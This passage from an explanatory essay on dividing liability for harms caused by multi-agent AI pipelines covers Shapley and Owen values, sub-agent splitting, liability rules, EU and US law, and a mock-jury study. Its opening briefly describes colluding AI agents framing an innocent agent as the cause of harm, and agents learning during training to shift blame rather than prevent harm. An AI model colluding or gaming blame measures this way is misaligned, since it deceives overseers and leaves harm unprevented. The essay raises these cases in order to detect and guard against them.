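Du and Chen also prove that colluding agents can make an innocent agent a real cause of harm by arranging for the harm to depend on part of its ordinary work. A replay would then correctly show that the harm would not have happened without the innocent agent. They propose treating an agent as culpable only if its own recorded conduct broke a duty set in advance. A harm table offers the same protection if the reference behaviour is due care, because an agent that takes due care is charged nothing. If the reference is the agent's absence, the innocent agent's last-in charge could be the whole loss.

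Developers can look for blame-shifting by recording the total harm as well as each agent's blame. If an agent's blame falls during training while the total harm stays the same, the agent has probably learned to shift blame rather than prevent harm.

### Splitting an agent in two

Listing A's model developer and deployer separately raised their combined Shapley share from 57 to 75. The number of agents can have a similar effect, and it can change from run to run because agents now routinely create sub-agents. Suppose A's developer replaces A with two sub-agents, A1 and A2. They might repeat each other's checks, so that a bad payment gets past them only if both err. Or each might perform a step the other relies on, so that an error by either lets the payment through.

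If both A1 and A2 must err, they replace A in each interaction term that included it, and the parties in each term still share it equally. For example, the interaction term of 18 between T and A is now split equally among T, A1 and A2. A1 and A2 both belong to A's developer, so the developer's share of that term rises from 9 to 12.

If either sub-agent is enough, the shares are easier to work out by imagining the parts joining in a random order. The 18 is lost once T and at least one sub-agent have joined. A sub-agent completes that combination only if T comes before both sub-agents, which happens in a third of the orders, so the developer pays 6. For the 54, both T and H must come before both sub-agents, which happens in a sixth of the orders, so the developer pays 9.

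| Interaction term | A as one party | Both sub-agents must err | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| T and A: 18 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| A and H: 36 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| T, A and H: 54 | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| **Combined share** | **57** | **75** | **39** |

With ten sub-agents instead of two, the combined share would be about 106 if harm occurs only when all of them err, and 18 if one error is enough.

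This gives developers poor incentives. They pay more for each loss that still occurs if they add a second check, though they should have fewer losses, and they pay less if they divide a job into many steps, any of which can fail.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same problem for people who sell training data and want larger shares, not smaller ones. If n parties are all necessary and one of them splits into k necessary parts, its Shapley share grows by a factor of

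nk / (n + k − 1)

For the 54, n is 3 and k is 2, so the factor is 1.5 and the share rises from 18 to 27. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can always assign exact Shapley shares to the names it is given and also prevent people from gaining by using more names. Whether splitting helps can also depend on the number of names. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example of a voter who gains power by dividing its votes between two names but loses power by dividing them among five.

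### The Owen value

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, removes the effect of splitting by grouping components that have the same owner. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation as a two-step process. The calculation uses a smaller table in which each group counts as one party. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls this table the quotient game.

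The method divides each interaction term equally among the owners whose components are involved in it, then divides each owner's share equally among that owner's components in the term. If both sub-agents must err, T's supplier and A's developer each pay 9 of the 18, and A1 and A2 are each responsible for 4.5.

| | T | A1 | A2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must err, Shapley value | 19.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25.5 |
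| Either is enough, Shapley value | 34.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 46.5 |
| Either case, Owen value | 27 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 36 |

The developer pays 57 in both cases, and T's and H's shares don't change. *Necessary players and values* (2024) explains that the shares of a group's members always add up to the share the group would have if each group were treated as a single party, and that a similar rule based on the Banzhaf index lacks this property.

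Under the Owen value, owners can still reduce their combined payment by merging. If T's supplier bought A's developer, the combined firm would pay 75 instead of 27 + 57 = 84, and H's employer would pay 45 instead of 36, though the merger would not change the pipeline's safety. Firms can avoid this by agreeing to keep the groups as they were when the contract was signed, even if one firm later buys another.

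### When the amounts add up

Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, a party cannot reduce its share of responsibility by splitting into several parties, even if the rule uses no information about owners. This holds when the parties contribute amounts of the same thing and the harm depends only on the total. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, treats every unit contributed as a separate party, so putting some units under another name does not change the responsibility assigned to them.

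In the earlier example where the amounts were 5 and 1 and the harm was the cube of the total, the larger party's share was 180 under the Aumann-Shapley rule and 170 under the Shapley value. If that party divides its amount equally between two agents, its Aumann-Shapley share stays at 180 but its Shapley share rises to 176.25. Under the Shapley value, it would therefore save money by merging the two agents.

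*Aumann-Shapley Pricing* proves that its rule is the only one that is additive, charges nothing for amounts that never affect the cost, and prevents gains from splitting and merging. The result doesn't help with A1 and A2, because they are different checks rather than units of the same thing. If the amounts are instead their probabilities of failing, the rule divides each product equally. When every failure is certain, it gives 75 and 39, the same as the Shapley value.

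### Knowing which agents belong together

To use the Owen value, firms need to know who controls each agent, and they can't rely on owners to volunteer this. A's developer would reveal that A1 and A2 have the same owner if that lowered its charge from 75 to 57, but would prefer to hide it if that raised the charge from 39 to 57.

Burnat and Davidson group data by similarity, which counters people who submit copies. In their tests on artificial data, sellers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names raised their payments to 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value. Grouping similar examples reduced this to 0.96 times. Similarity can't reveal that someone has divided a dataset into parts that don't overlap. Burnat and Davidson suggest detecting this with evidence such as linked accounts and identity checks.

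Similarity is an even weaker guide for grouping agents, so they have to be grouped using records of who controls them. Two competing firms may rent the same model and have agents that write almost identically, while one firm's lookup tool and payment agent may not resemble each other at all.

In Du and Chen's audit system, every agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key and cites the messages it acted on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signatures show which key holder sent each message, unless the key was stolen, but one firm can hold many keys. A pipeline that charges by owner therefore also needs a register linking each key to a firm that has agreed to pay. Sub-agents should sign under the registered identity of the agent that created them, so that adding sub-agents doesn't add parties.

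## From shares to payment under the law

When every component has a named firm behind it, a victim knows whom to sue, but how much the victim can collect from each firm depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then claim contribution from the others.

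Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a loss of $100,000. The victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. The rich defendant owes $1,000 under several liability, but the victim can collect $99,000 from that defendant under joint and several liability.

In the Tesla case, the company owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the full $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for the driver's settlement.

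### When the tool supplier is insolvent

If everyone can pay, both rules lead to the same result in the payment case. Whoever pays the company first, contribution claims bring the final payments back to $27,000 for T's supplier, $57,000 for A's developer and $36,000 for H's employer.

Now suppose T's supplier is insolvent and pays nothing, and H works for an outside firm. Someone has to bear the missing 27.

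| Rule | A's developer | H's employer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 57 | 36 | 27 |
| Joint and several, A's developer pays first and bears the shortfall | 84 | 36 | 0 |
| Joint and several, shortfall divided over the whole loss | 73.5 | 46.5 | 0 |
| Joint and several, shortfall divided payment by payment | 75 | 45 | 0 |

Several liability leaves the shortfall with the company. Joint and several liability moves it to the other firms, but those firms must still settle how to divide it. In the second row, the company collects 120 from A's developer, which can recover only H's own share of 36.

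American law more often divides a shortfall in proportion to the remaining shares, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California case, the court raised the solvent parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. The third row applies that method to the whole loss.

The last row applies it to each payment separately. T's 27 is made up of 9 for the small order and 18 for the large one. H's fault did not contribute to the loss of the small order, so A's developer takes over the whole 9, and the two firms split the 18. This seems fairer to H's employer, though the difference is only about 1.5.

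For the same reason, the company couldn't collect all 120 from H's employer. Joint liability covers only harm that the party helped cause, and H's fault contributed to only 90 of the loss, while A's contributed to all four payments.

If H is the company's own employee, H's fault counts as the company's, and under comparative negligence the company's claim falls by 36, to 84. If T's supplier is insolvent, the company would bear 63 of the loss under several liability and 36 under joint and several liability. A court could also make the company share the shortfall. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, another California case from 1983, the court divided an insolvent defendant's part two to one between a driver who was 20% at fault for her own loss and a defendant who was 10% at fault. Dividing T's 27 in proportion to fault among the company and the solvent parties would leave the company with 46.5 of the loss.

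Many US states use thresholds. In some, a defendant owes the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a set level, such as 51%. In others, victims recover nothing once their own share reaches 50% or 51%. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim bars the claim.

A's share of 57 is 47.5% of the loss, so A's developer would owe only 57 under a 51% threshold. But when T's contract required only weekly updates, A's share was 75, or 62.5%, and the developer could owe the whole loss. A court may also combine shares. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold. A firm that supplied both T and A would have a combined share of 70%.

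### The EU's product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it took every care. It can avoid liability by proving one of a few defences, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

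The directive doesn't cover the payment case because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data, not for lost money alone. It doesn't cover the PocketOS deletion either, because it excludes data that the victim used for professional purposes. It also leaves leaks of personal data to other laws.

Suppose instead that a home-heating system has the same structure as the payment pipeline. T is an online service that supplies weather data, A is an agent that controls the boiler, and H is an operator at a monitoring centre. The same pattern of faults bursts the pipes and ruins $120,000 worth of a family's property.

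A's developer, which sells the complete system, is liable for defects in its own software and in any component it built in. T's supplier is also liable if its data service made the system defective. The directive counts such services as components when the manufacturer integrates them or agrees to their integration. T's supplier can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the system's design or from the developer's instructions.

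When several firms are liable for the same damage, the family can hold them jointly and severally liable. A third party's fault, such as H's mistake, doesn't reduce what the family can collect from A's developer. If the reviewer had been a member of the family and had ignored the alarm, a court could reduce the award.

After paying the family, A's developer can seek recourse from T's supplier. The European Parliament and Council left the method of division to national law, but they made one exception to the right of recourse for small software firms. If T's supplier was a small enterprise when it released the component, and A's developer had waived its right of recourse by contract, the developer bears T's 27 itself, even though T's supplier could pay.

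Under the directive, a volunteer who publishes free software outside any business is not liable for it, but a manufacturer who builds it into a commercial product is. No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, so a liability cap applies only between firms. If every liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but they don't have to.

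The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025). Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and many are likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

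These delays matter because a directive binds governments rather than private firms. In a country without a new law, a victim generally has to rely on the old rules, though courts should interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Colorado and California

Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans or insurance. In a lawsuit over unlawful discrimination by such a system, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to "their relative fault for the violation". The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by x.AI could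 delay it.

Suppose a landlord's screening tool unlawfully rejects an applicant, which would not have happened without both the developer's biased model and the landlord's careless choice of setting. The Shapley value would divide the damages equally between the developer and the landlord. A jury that thought the developer had behaved much worse could assign 80% to the developer and 20% to the landlord. That division seems to fit the term "relative fault" better, since the term covers conduct as well as causation.

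The law also bars a developer and a deployer from agreeing that one will cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts, although either can buy insurance. A fixed percentage might therefore be void in discrimination cases if it left one firm paying for the other's fault. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves any that already exists in place.

The Colorado General Assembly also defined "meaningful human review", which deployers must offer, as far as is commercially reasonable, to people who receive an adverse decision. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the system and enough information to understand its output, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system. This definition can serve as the reference behaviour for a reviewer. H, who approved a batch without reading it, would fall well short of it.

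California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. A's developer could therefore point to T's outdated records and H's missed review, but could not defend itself by claiming that A acted autonomously.

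None of these three laws prescribes a formula, and Colorado's doesn't specify how to measure relative fault. Firms and courts could use a Shapley share under any of them.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, want the law to match liability more closely to each party's role. They suggest presuming that everyone involved in a complex technology is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial liability for partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. T's supplier might then have to mark old records as old, even if it had no duty to update them. The proposal would stop parties from escaping liability by blaming one another, but it too leaves open how large each partial liability should be.

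### How mock jurors divide fault

In the United States, juries often set the percentages. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when generative AI is involved. In their preregistered experiment, 199 American participants each judged two of four stories. In one story, an AI system deleted a business's files, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how their percentages would become payments under the law, and could revise them while a calculator showed the result.

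Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 97 of all 389 valid answers. The share was close to 40% in the two stories where the deployer had helped cause the harm, and between 10% and 16% in the other two.

The AI's share often moved to people other than its deployer. Three participants who began with identical percentages show how differently this could go.

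| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One scaled up the other shares | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One shifted fault to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and every defendant could pay, the victim would receive $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) gave the victim, the user or both more fault than they would have had if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share. Some of these increases were only rescaling, as in the third row of the table. The victim or user received more than their rescaled share in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

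Whether 73% or 27% is the better measure depends on whether the deployer should be responsible for everything its AI does. Employers are usually responsible for what their employees do, but Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to extending this principle to AI. A harm table avoids the problem if it lists A's developer as the party from the start, because the jury then has no share to reassign.

The last phase tested whether people adjust their findings to reach a result they prefer. Some participants learned of a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability for a defendant at least 51% at fault, while others learned of rules without one. After participants learned of the threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The estimated shifts in the victim's favour under the four rules ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and none was statistically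 reliable. For the four rules combined, the estimated shift was 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

A few participants did seem to aim for the threshold. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, which the story didn't mention. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the claim from being barred. Nobody who explained such a change mentioned the money.

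Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make negligent deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault, but the evidence for this is limited. For the 51% rule, the interval extends to almost 15 points, so the rule could still have a substantial effect. The participants also decided alone, without seeing a real victim or knowing whether any defendant could pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue, who found in 2012 that real juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where doing so would bar the claim. That comparison can't establish cause, but it suggests that thresholds may matter more in court than in an online survey.

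Joint and several liability would also help only some of these victims. It protects a victim when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when fault shifts to the victim. Some fault shifted to the victim in 40 of the 97 answers, and in 17 of those 40, some also shifted to the user.

### Does the payment rule change how careful people are?

The theory of precaution suggests that the payment rule should affect how much care people take, and changes in US law offer a way to test this. Most states have limited joint and several liability since the 1980s. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that accidental death rates fell after these reforms, which they interpret as a sign that potential wrongdoers took more care. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found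 fewer complications of labour after such reforms.

This may seem surprising, because the reforms reduced what a victim could collect from any one defendant. The likely explanation is that joint and several liability encourages victims to pursue whoever has the most money, such as a hospital, while a doctor who was also at fault may pay little. Once each defendant owes only its own share, victims have more reason to pursue them all, and less wealthy defendants have more reason to be careful.

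In the payment case, the company might collect 120 from A's developer and never sue T's supplier. The developer could claim 27 from the supplier, but wouldn't bother if a second lawsuit cost 30. Under several liability, the company would lose 27 by leaving the supplier out, and adding it to the existing lawsuit might cost much less than 30. T's supplier would then have more reason to keep its records up to date.

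But the change also reduces the pressure on the wealthier party to be careful. In the payment case, an improvement in A prevents far more loss than a similar one in T, so losses could easily rise if several liability made T's supplier more careful and A's developer less careful. In Carvell, Currie and MacLeod's model, the better rule depends on whether courts can observe care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm.

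Both of these conditions may differ for AI. Firms in a pipeline can log what each component did, whereas courts often have to reconstruct a road accident or a birth from memories and incomplete notes. The firms also choose one another and can demand insurance or a deposit before they start. The studies concern deaths and births, not lost money or deleted data. States that limited joint and several liability often changed other parts of their injury law at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one reform. The studies are good evidence that the payment rule can affect care, but they don't show which rule would make AI pipelines safer.

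### What a court would need

In a US federal court, the party offering an expert's calculation must show that the calculation more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A computed share of responsibility could fail this test at several points.

The calculation has to address the question before the court. The Shapley value splits each interaction term equally, while a jury deciding relative fault can consider what each party knew and intended. An expert could more easily defend presenting the interaction terms of 12, 18, 36 and 54 as estimates of what each combination of faults caused, and leaving the jury to divide each term. The jury then wouldn't charge anyone for harm they didn't help cause, as the Restatement's two steps require, and the expert wouldn't be presenting equal division as a scientific finding.

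The reference behaviour also needs a legal basis, such as a contract, a safety rule or evidence of normal practice. A's share ranged from 30 to 75 under four plausible standards, so an expert who reported only one figure would hide the most important assumption. The opposing side should be able to change the standard and repeat the calculation.

The court would need evidence that the replays matched the original run, and a margin of error for each share. The margin is especially important near a threshold. With a 51% threshold, A's developer could owe the full loss if its share reached 61.2. Its estimated share is 57, and the standard error after 800 replays can be as high as 4.5, so the threshold may be less than one standard error away. If the share crossed the threshold, the company could collect $120,000 from the developer instead of about $61,000. In such a case, the firms should run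 more replays, or the court should treat the question as undecided and rely on the burden of proof.

Someone must also connect each agent to a person or firm that can pay. The standard protocols agents use to communicate can show that an agent existed and had technical permission to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't show who was legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone had validly given it authority to act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose a registry they designed, which ties every agent to a legal person. Between firms that already have contracts with one another, a register of signing keys would make that connection more simply.

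Victims in the EU will often be able to win without any of this. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if it thinks this is proportionate. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

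These presumptions help the victim establish that a manufacturer is liable, but they don't determine how the manufacturers should split the compensation. A computed share will therefore probably be most useful in the later claim for contribution or recourse, where the firms have the logs and may already have agreed on how to compute it.
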